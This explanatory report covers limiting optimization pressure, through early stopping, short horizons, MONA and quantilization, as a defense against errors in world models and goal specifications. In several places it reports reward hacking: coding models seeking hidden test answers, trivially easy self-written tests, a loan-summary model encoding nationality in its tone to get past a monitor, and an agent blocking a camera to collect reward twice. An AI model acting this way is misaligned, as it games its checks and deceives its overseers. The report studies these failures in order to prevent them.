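# Limiting optimization pressure as a defense against errors in an AI system's world model and in its goal specification

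## Two errors an optimizer can exploit: wrong predictions and incomplete specifications

Limiting optimization pressure means making an AI system search less hard than it could for the highest-scoring action. It might stop a search early, pick at random among decent plans, or stay close to what people usually do. The idea comes from AI safety research and is motivated by the concern that a system searching for the highest-scoring plan will also find plans whose scores are wrong. A score can be wrong because the system mispredicts what a plan will do or, even when the prediction is right, because the standard for grading the result leaves out something people care about.

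An AI system's *world model* takes a situation and a plan and predicts the outcome, which may be a few numbers, a video or a probability distribution. The *specification* grades outcomes, and may be a reward function, a set of software tests or a safety rule. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" use the same two terms. Applying the specification to the predicted outcome gives the *proxy score*, the number the system optimizes. The *true value* of a plan is how good its actual outcome is, counting everything that matters. Systems optimize a proxy because nobody can compute the true value in advance.

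A *base policy* is a reference way of acting, usually that of people doing the task or of a model that imitates them. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities that the base policy gives to the possible plans. The defenses rely on the assumption that typical behavior under the base policy is acceptable.

### Splitting the score

Write S for the specification's grade of an outcome and U for its true worth. The proxy score is S(predicted outcome) and the true value is U(actual outcome). Adding and subtracting S(actual outcome) splits the gap between them:

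proxy score = true value + prediction error + specification error

prediction error = S(predicted outcome) − S(actual outcome)

specification error = S(actual outcome) − U(actual outcome)

This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about the system. Positive errors are the dangerous ones, since they make a plan look better than it is. Negative errors make the system pass over good plans, which wastes value more quietly. When a system picks a plan because of a large positive prediction error, researchers call it *model exploitation*. *Specification exploitation* is picking a plan because of a large positive specification error, and where the specification is a reward function the usual name is *reward hacking*. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines both formally, as reversed rankings of policies.)

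A maze example in *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows why it helps to distinguish the two errors. The example compares two predicted routes from the same start to the same goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because the world model lets the agent pass through a wall. The error is entirely in the prediction, not in the goal of arriving quickly. But someone asked which route does the task better may well choose the three-step one, so collecting more feedback about the task would reinforce the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead propose asking people which route is physically realistic.

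### Why the highest score collects errors

Errors that are too low as often as too high do not cancel out when an optimizer selects the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the selected option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If three options have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

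*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof in two steps. First, the chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option and a true value no higher, so the chosen option is overestimated by at least as much. Second, if estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of the truly best option averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen option is at least zero.

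Only the last sentence of that argument requires unbiased estimates. The comparison before it holds for every choice, whatever the source of the error, so it still holds if "overestimate" is replaced with the sum of prediction error and specification error. An optimizer that picks the option with the highest proxy score cannot favor true value over either kind of error, because the score is the sum of all three.

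An error that is the same for every plan does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking. The excess is also smaller when the options differ widely in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average excess drops to 0.54 and the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) Adding options increases the excess, but slowly if the errors are normally distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound: the largest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N), or about 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. Errors that are zero almost everywhere and enormous in a few places are much worse, as when the world model treats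 a wall as open space.

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate back toward the value expected before the analysis. It works if someone can supply probability distributions for the values and the errors. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from, and it is hard to see how anyone could supply them for a specification that omits something nobody thought of.

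Goodhart's law, the popular version of the same worry, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the law and repeats an earlier classification of faulty reward functions into misweighting (the right factors with the wrong weights), ontological errors (a proxy in place of the intended quantity) and scope errors (a measurement that covers too little of the world).

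### Documented cases

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reported that a planner working from predicted video could exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function, and that this made its performance inconsistent.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how a planner exploits errors in a world model. It tests a published world model, DINO-WM, on a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted endings lie closest to the goal, draws the next batch around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round. Success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60. The predicted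 distance to the goal kept shrinking throughout.

They traced the cause to the training data, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions. The world model therefore underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the planner drifted toward actions that were too large. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the same planner with the same 30 rounds reached 82%. So hard search was harmful because of that error.

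One of their measurements matches the decomposition above almost exactly. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 the figure was 44%, so the planner was by then selecting mostly on error. The predicted cost also separated failing plans from working ones only about as well as chance.

A world model can make wrong predictions even when no optimizer is searching for them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations, ran the altered versions and kept 484 that failed. A released world model scored 79% of those failures as likely successes. Search makes this worse because planners can propose action sequences unlike anything in the training data, where prediction errors are large, as Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) describe in *Closing the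 Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Training a policy inside the world model carries the same risk. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a predicted video in which a grasp succeeds, although it failed on the real robot. They warn that learning from such predictions rewards a policy for exploiting them.

Model exploitation does not always occur. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier plan had solved. The rate was 14% to 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six, including two where it was zero. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports that predicted and actual returns stayed close on a simulated swing-up task, and suggests that a short prediction horizon and constant replanning may explain this.

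A model can exploit an incomplete specification without making any wrong prediction. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on software repair, with passing hidden tests standing in for a correct fix, and found that on hard problems nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. A fix that a model looked up really would pass the tests, but the specification doesn't cover how the model got it. Gui had blocked access to the answers, so the study recorded only attempts. Gui attributes these attempts to earlier training environments that leaked answers. Exploit rates vary widely between models and test settings. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

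### Measuring distance from the base policy

Researchers measure how aggressively a system optimizes by comparing it with the base policy. The *density ratio* of an action is the system's probability of taking it divided by the base policy's. Suppose the base policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the system takes each half the time. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

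*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of that ratio over the system's own actions:

KL = 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The KL divergence is zero for a system identical to the base policy and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for one that always takes B. If the system ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, both that action's density ratio and the KL divergence are infinite.

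The KL divergence can be small even when the density ratio for some behavior is large. If the base policy does B once in a thousand times and the system does it once in a hundred, the density ratio of B is 10. The KL divergence is still only about 0.014 nats, because it is an average over the system's behavior and the system rarely does B. If B is catastrophic, the catastrophe has become ten times as frequent with little change in the KL divergence.

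### A running example

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A system can choose among four kinds of plan.

| Kind of plan | Share under the base distribution | Proxy score | True value | Prediction error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits a prediction error | 0.05% | 10 | −100 | 110 | 0 |
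| Exploits a specification gap | 0.05% | 10 | −100 | 0 | 110 |

The base policy's average true value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 3 + 0.001 × (−100) = 1.097. It does stumble into disaster, once in a thousand plans, and that costs it 0.1 on average. A maximizer takes a plan with a proxy score of 10 every time. If it splits its choices evenly between the two exploiting kinds, the comparison looks like this, with each kind of plan treated as one action:

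| Way of choosing | Average proxy score | Average true value | Largest density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.207 | 1.097 | 1 | 0 nats |
| Maximizer | 10 | −100 | 1,000 | 6.9 nats |

Repairing only the world model would not help the maximizer. It would then always choose options that exploit the specification gap, and would still average −100. Perfecting the specification but keeping the old world model would fail in the same way.

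*Selection pressure* is how strongly the choice tilts toward high proxy scores compared with the base policy, and it can fall between these extremes. One simple way to vary it is to draw n plans from the base distribution, keep the one with the highest proxy score, and change n. In the example, n = 7 gives an average true value of about 1.32, better than the base policy. At n = 100 the average is about −6.8, because nearly one batch in ten contains an exploiting plan, and the system always picks such a plan when the batch has one.

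*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes a similar curve for a small set of possible outputs. As selection strengthens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. With a different faulty proxy on the same outputs, true reward falls from the start, even under weak selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for both patterns, as well as steady improvement and an early loss that later turns into a gain.

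The invented table oversimplifies the problem by making the two kinds of plan that exploit errors equally rare under the base distribution and equally harmful, so any rule based only on scores and base probabilities treats them alike. Real prediction errors and specification gaps may not be so evenly matched. That leaves open whether choosing less aggressively still protects against both, and how much of the gap between the base policy's 1.097 and a good plan's 3 it gives up.

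## What the two kinds of exploitation share, and how the planning horizon affects them

A system that exploits a wrong prediction and one that exploits an incomplete specification both rank a worse plan above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses such reversed rankings to define reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to world models and examines when reversals are avoidable.

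Both papers describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it earns, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Value depends on the policy, the reward function (the specification) and the transition probabilities, which the world model estimates.

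Take two policies, and call the truly better one π and the other π′.

- *Model exploitation* is possible if π′ has the higher value when the world model's transition probabilities replace the true ones. The reward function stays the same.
- *Reward hacking* is possible if π′ has the higher value when a proxy reward function replaces the true one. The transition probabilities stay the same.

The running example contains a reversed pair of each kind, because an ordinary plan is better than either exploiting plan by 101 but scores worse by 9.

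### Why reversed pairs are almost unavoidable

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is safe, because ignoring the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the owner's preferences. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, leaving things out of a proxy is harmless if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

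Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can randomize. If the robot cleans only the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, it earns 0.5 on average from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

The same problem arises in general when policies can randomize, and the proof is short if they can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two ways of scoring policies never rank a pair in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy. A weighted coin can choose between these two, picking the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both of the coin's scores rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy ties with the coin at some λ under each score.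 If those two values of λ differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would rank above the policy under one score and below it under the other, contradicting the assumption. The two values must therefore agree for every policy, so the two scores rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved this for reward functions. The proof requires only that the coin's score is the weighted average of the two policies' scores, so it also works for world models.

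The argument that relies on remembering a coin flip does not apply to policies that choose actions from the current state alone. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues used the linearity of value in the reward function, which means, for example, that doubling every reward doubles the value. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so their proof does not cover world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces it with an argument about gradients that covers both reward functions and world models.

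A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. At any policy, the true value and the proxy value each have a gradient, the direction in which that value rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. A tiny step in that direction and a tiny step in the opposite direction produce two policies that form a reversed pair.

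The only exception is when the gradients point the same way at every policy in the region. The paper proves that the two values then rank all policies alike, including those outside the region, because ratios of polynomials that agree in this way in one small area must do so everywhere.

The argument relies on making small changes to a policy in every direction, so the policy set must contain an *open subset*, meaning some policy together with all policies that differ from it slightly. For any such set, by the theorem, there are three possibilities: the proxy ranks the policies exactly as the truth does, either the proxy or the truth gives every policy the same value, or a reversed pair exists.

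In the running example, the direction is a shift of probability from ordinary plans to exploiting ones. Shifting a small share x raises the average proxy score by 9x and lowers the average true value by 101x, so any x above zero gives a reversed pair.

The theorem implies that reversed pairs remain under two obvious ways of restricting the set to policies a competent system might end up with. The first is to keep only policies whose value is within some margin of the best. This set includes every policy sufficiently close to the best one, so it contains an open subset and the theorem applies. Accepting any near-optimal policy is one way to model satisficing, so satisficing in this sense does not eliminate reversed pairs. The second is to keep only nearly deterministic policies, which take one action in each state with probability at least, say, 0.99. This set also contains an open subset,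 because the action probabilities can still vary slightly.

### Where the two kinds differ

For every case of model exploitation, some faulty reward function would cause the same reversal even with perfect predictions. In such a case, policy π is truly better than policy π′, but the world model ranks π′ higher. Each policy has an *occupancy measure*, the discounted count of how often it really takes each action in each state. The faulty reward function assigns each action in each state a reward equal to the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward function, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is always positive, while the true reward function still ranks π higher.

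The construction reproduces one reversal but doesn't guarantee how the new reward function ranks other policies. It also produces a reward function that nobody would write by hand. So a defense tested against realistic specification errors may not handle realistic prediction errors.

The reverse translation, from an error in the reward function to an error in the world model, is not always possible. Suppose the true reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the system takes action A, and the proxy gives 1 whenever it takes action B. At γ = 0.9, always taking A has a true value of 10 and a proxy value of 0, while always taking B has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 10. No error in the world model could reverse the ranking of these two policies, because each takes the same action in every state and the reward depends only on the action, not on where it leads.

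Another difference appears when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, as when a system with finitely many states and actions never randomizes. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always a safe, non-constant proxy reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one. Their proof gradually changes the true reward function into its negative, which reverses every preference between policies, so at some point a first pair of policies must tie. The reward function at that point is a safe proxy because it has turned a preference into a tie without reversing any.

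*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in their true order, rank them in reverse, or tie them all.

World models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, and the system starts in either with equal probability. It earns 1 each time it takes action A in the first state or action B in the second. The example compares three policies, with γ = 0.9. One earns the reward in both states and is worth 10, and another earns it in neither and is worth 0. The third always takes A, so it earns the reward only in the first state and is worth something between 0 and 10. This order holds whatever the transition probabilities are, so every world model ranks the three policies correctly, and no model can rank them differently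 yet safely.

The counterexample disproves a general existence claim, but this is less worrying than it sounds because no world model can do any harm in that example. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a world model that is imperfect but still safe.

### How much a reversed pair matters

A reversed pair shows that some improvement in the proxy would make things worse, but not that a system will ever make that change. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, partly because it treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value the same as one with a high proxy score and a low true value. A policy that would do enormous good but has a low proxy score forms a reversed pair with almost every other policy, yet an optimizer is unlikely to find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. The exception they worry about is a simple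 behavior with a low proxy score and a high true value. A system may learn it early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon it as optimization continues.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which counts a policy optimized for the proxy as reward hacking only if it earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In the running example, keeping the highest-scoring of a hundred plans is reward hacking under this definition. Keeping the highest-scoring of seven is not, because its average true reward is still higher than the base policy's. The strict definition does not distinguish the two, because both belong to reversed pairs.

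*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also takes the size of a reversal into account. It introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if one policy is truly better by more than ε and the other is better by more than ε according to the world model. A model with no such reversals can still rank two policies wrongly, but only if the true difference or the predicted difference is at most ε. This weaker requirement makes a positive result possible, and that result depends on how far ahead the system plans.

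### The safe horizon

A discount factor of γ gives an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 means about ten steps and γ = 0.99 about a hundred. Shortening the horizon reduces selection pressure because the planner no longer selects plans for rewards far in the future.

Suppose that in the running example a good plan earns its 3 at the first step, while an exploiting plan earns nothing until the second step, when it earns 10. The planner then compares 3 with 10γ. It picks the good plan if γ is below 0.3 (an effective horizon of about 1.4 steps) and an exploiting plan of either kind if γ is above that. If the exploiting plans earn their 10 at the first step, shortening the horizon cannot exclude them.

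A short horizon also doesn't keep the system near a base policy. A planner that looks one step ahead still always takes the top-scoring action, even if people would almost never take it, so the density ratio can be as large as it is with a long horizon.

The *safe horizon* is the longest effective horizon at which a world model is guaranteed to produce no reversal larger than ε. It depends on the model error δ, the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

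H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 gives 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 gives 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

That comparison is slightly unfair to long horizons because it uses a fixed tolerance of 1. A policy can earn at most 11 over an effective horizon of 11 steps and at most 101 over one of 101 steps, so the same tolerance is stricter for the longer horizon. The last column of the table uses the same bound but sets the tolerance at a tenth of the largest possible value.

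| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a policy's predicted value can be from its true value. The limit is h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. In a reversal larger than ε, the true and predicted gaps between the two policies' values have opposite signs, and their sizes add up to more than 2ε. The predicted value of at least one policy must then be off by more than ε, which is impossible if the limit is no larger than ε.

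A two-state example shows that the bound is also tight. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, action A always keeps the system in the rewarding state, while action B carries a 1% risk per step of moving it to the other. The world model has the two actions swapped. The resulting reversal is exactly 1 at an effective horizon of 11, and 50.5 at a horizon of 101, which is half the total reward available.

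Most model errors cause much less harm than the bound allows, and the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it does. The paper compares pairs of transition models in a three-state task with an effective horizon of 10, using policies that have the same action probabilities in every state. An error of 0.81 produced a reversal of 0.66, while the bound allows 8.79. A smaller error of 0.64 produced a larger reversal of 4.35, and an error of 0.14 produced none.

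The guarantee is weakest against rare, large errors. δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so a world model whose only error is that it lets the agent walk through one wall has δ = 1. Its safe horizon at tolerance 1 is two steps, the same as for a model that is wrong everywhere.

The theorem also assumes that the reward depends on the current state and action, and that the system knows it exactly. At γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, the world model then drops out of the calculation and model exploitation becomes impossible. Many planners, however, apply the specification to a predicted outcome, and for them one wrong prediction about the very next step is enough. And the theorem offers no protection against a wrong reward function at any horizon. (Robust decision processes, by contrast, keep the horizon and plan for the worst of a set of transition probabilities.)

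### Planner overfitting

The safe-horizon theorem uses the same discount factor γ for planning and for judging the result. But shortening the planner's horizon doesn't make people care less about the long run. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) let the system plan with a smaller γ and judged the resulting policy with the original one, γ_eval. When the world model comes from limited data, planning with the smaller γ can give a better policy than planning with γ_eval, even when both are judged with γ_eval.

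They explain this as a kind of overfitting. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is just one (barring ties), which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The count never falls as γ increases, and for γ close to 1, almost every deterministic policy can be optimal. A longer horizon therefore gives errors in the world model more ways to change which policy looks best, much as extra options do in the optimizer's curse.

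Their bound on the loss is the sum of two terms:

cost of short-sightedness = R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

cost of model error = 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(log(2·S·A·N/p) / (2n))

Here R_max is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and p is the probability that the bound fails. As γ rises toward γ_eval, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so an intermediate horizon may be best, and the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate. The bound is more useful for showing this tradeoff than for estimating the loss, since with γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone permits a loss of 90% of the maximum possible.

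The experiments showed the predicted pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated random tasks with ten states and two actions, estimated a world model from 2 to 20 observations of each action in each state, and planned with different values of γ. A longer horizon always gave a better policy when evaluated in the estimated model. In the real task, performance improved with the horizon up to a point and then got worse. With more data, performance peaked at a longer horizon.

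In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) replicated this and tried two other restraints. They also proved a bound on the loss from planning within any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the loss the restriction would cause under perfect knowledge, plus twice the world model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the set. Enlarging the set reduces the first term and can only increase the second.

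One of the new restraints has the system plan as if it will take a random action some fraction of the time, which makes it hard to tailor a policy to a quirk of the model. A moderate fraction worked best, and the best fraction fell as the model improved. The discount factor showed nearly the same pattern in reverse. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions and a lower discount factor may work the same way, since random actions make the distant future less predictable and so give it less weight.

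The other approach was to limit the size of the policy network. They collected 40,000 episodes from Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft, trained a neural network to predict its dynamics, and then trained policies inside that learned model. Larger policy networks kept doing better in the learned model, but their performance in the actual simulator declined once they had more than about 250 hidden units.

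The theory does not predict these experimental results well. For the random tasks, Arumugam and colleagues calculated that Jiang and colleagues' bound favors γ = 0 below about 50,000 observations and the full horizon above about 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate horizons worked best with as few as 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. Anyone choosing a horizon would therefore have to find it by trial, which requires access to the real task or a reliable test.

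*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) refined the idea by setting a separate horizon for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it. This helps when the world model is bad in only a few places. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon grew longer with more data and with more weight on accurate prior knowledge. Lefebvre and Durand conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) that shorter horizons may be especially useful when the system can observe only part of the state.

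Poor results at long range can come from errors in the goal specification as well as in the world model. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using a learned world model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. With the same world model and a different measure of distance to the goal, success was 98% at both ranges. In this report's terms, the drop came from the specification rather than from compounding prediction errors, so shortening the horizon would not have fixed its cause. The paper concludes that the measure has to reflect whether the agent can get from one place to another.

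*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained world models on a two-room navigation task. The model with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst for long-range planning. The paper suggests that a more accurate model may distinguish more sharply between plans and so push the optimizer toward extreme actions. But the models also differed in how much history they used, and three models are too few to separate the explanations. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found that, with a better objective, the most accurate predictor was also the best long-range planner.

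### Myopic training and specification gaps

Short horizons can also help when every prediction is right and the reward function is wrong, because some ways of exploiting a reward function take preparation. This reason is separate from the argument about overfitting to limited data, which doesn't apply in that case. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking *multi-step* if at least two steps were necessary for the high reward and neither would have been enough alone. *Single-step* reward hacking is one undesired action that gets a high reward by itself.

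Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximize

reward now + expected future rewards

and MONA replaces the second part, so that the system maximizes

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Training does not reward an early step for setting up a trick that the overseer did not foresee.

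In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA and the same feedback, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

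In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got past a monitor by encoding nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationality labels, whereas the MONA model's did not. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

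The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a small grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. With perfect approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to block the camera. The agent computed its policy by value iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, so prediction errors did not cause the bad behavior at longer horizons.

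The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and approved the summary if the decision was right. The encoding came back because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone. Approval based on foresight avoids this, but it makes the overseer's expectations part of the score. If the overseer wrongly expects an action to turn out well, the system has a reason to take it, and the prediction error is then the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of incentives confirms that a MONA agent still has a reason to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making the action look better than it is.

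MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers, which takes no preparation. A chatbot can gain approval in a single reply by telling users what they want to hear. Even multi-step reward hacking remains possible if a system picked up a tendency toward it outside this training, because MONA removes a reward for such behavior but does not forbid it.

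The designer chooses how much a system does in one step. A step could be one line of code or a whole program, and a system that writes a whole program in one step can hide in it anything that would otherwise have taken several steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided the system cannot do unacceptable damage within that step. They expect that steps would have to be very short for a system far more capable than its overseers, but they do not know how short.

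## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary behavior

A planner with a short horizon can still take its highest-scoring action every time, however strange that action is. *Quantilization* prevents this by limiting how much more often the system takes any action than the base policy does. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of her work, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market. Its goal doesn't cover market crashes, so a maximizer has no reason to avoid causing one.

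### The procedure

A *quantilizer* has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. Take the base distribution, for example all the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely a person is to choose each.
2. Rank the plans by proxy score.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities add up to q. If the last plan would push the total above q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
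4. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

With q = 0.1, the system picks a random plan from the top 10% of what the base policy does. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only plans the base policy might choose. The top 10% is a share of probability, not of the number of plans, so a million bizarre plans that people would almost never try take up almost none of that share.

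In the running example, the exploiting plans (0.1%) and the good plans (9.9%) together make up the top 10%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a good plan 99% of the time and an exploiting plan 1% of the time. Its average true value is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−100) = 1.97, compared with 1.097 for the base policy and −100 for the maximizer.

### The bound on hidden cost

A plan's *total error* is the sum of its prediction error and specification error. It is 110 for the exploiting plans and 0 for the others. Taylor's guarantee assumes that total error is never negative, so a plan can be worse than its score but not better.

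Write D(a) for the base policy's probability of plan a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the hidden cost. A plan above the cutoff has Q(a) = D(a)/q, a plan below it has Q(a) = 0, and a plan on the cutoff falls somewhere between. So the density ratio Q(a)/D(a) never exceeds 1/q. Multiplying by the cost of each plan and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base policy, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

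If k is the base policy's expected hidden cost, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The designer doesn't need to know which plans have a hidden cost or what causes it. The derivation doesn't depend on why a score is too high, so the bound appears to cover prediction errors as well as specification errors.

In the running example, the base policy's expected hidden cost is 0.001 × 110 = 0.11, and the quantilizer's at q = 0.1 is 0.01 × 110 = 1.1. This is ten times as much, the most the bound allows, because every exploiting plan has a top score. If these plans were spread evenly over the ranking, the quantilizer would choose them no more often than the base policy does.

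### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee earns a higher average proxy score. If a rule takes some plan more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, and that plan carries all the hidden cost, then the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base policy's, which breaks the guarantee. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost function must therefore take each plan a with probability at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer earns the highest average score within that limit because it gives the best plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

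The proof treats hidden costs as if an adversary had placed them. That is the right standard if the designer knows only their average under the base policy. A designer who knows more, for example that certain plans are safe, can do better.

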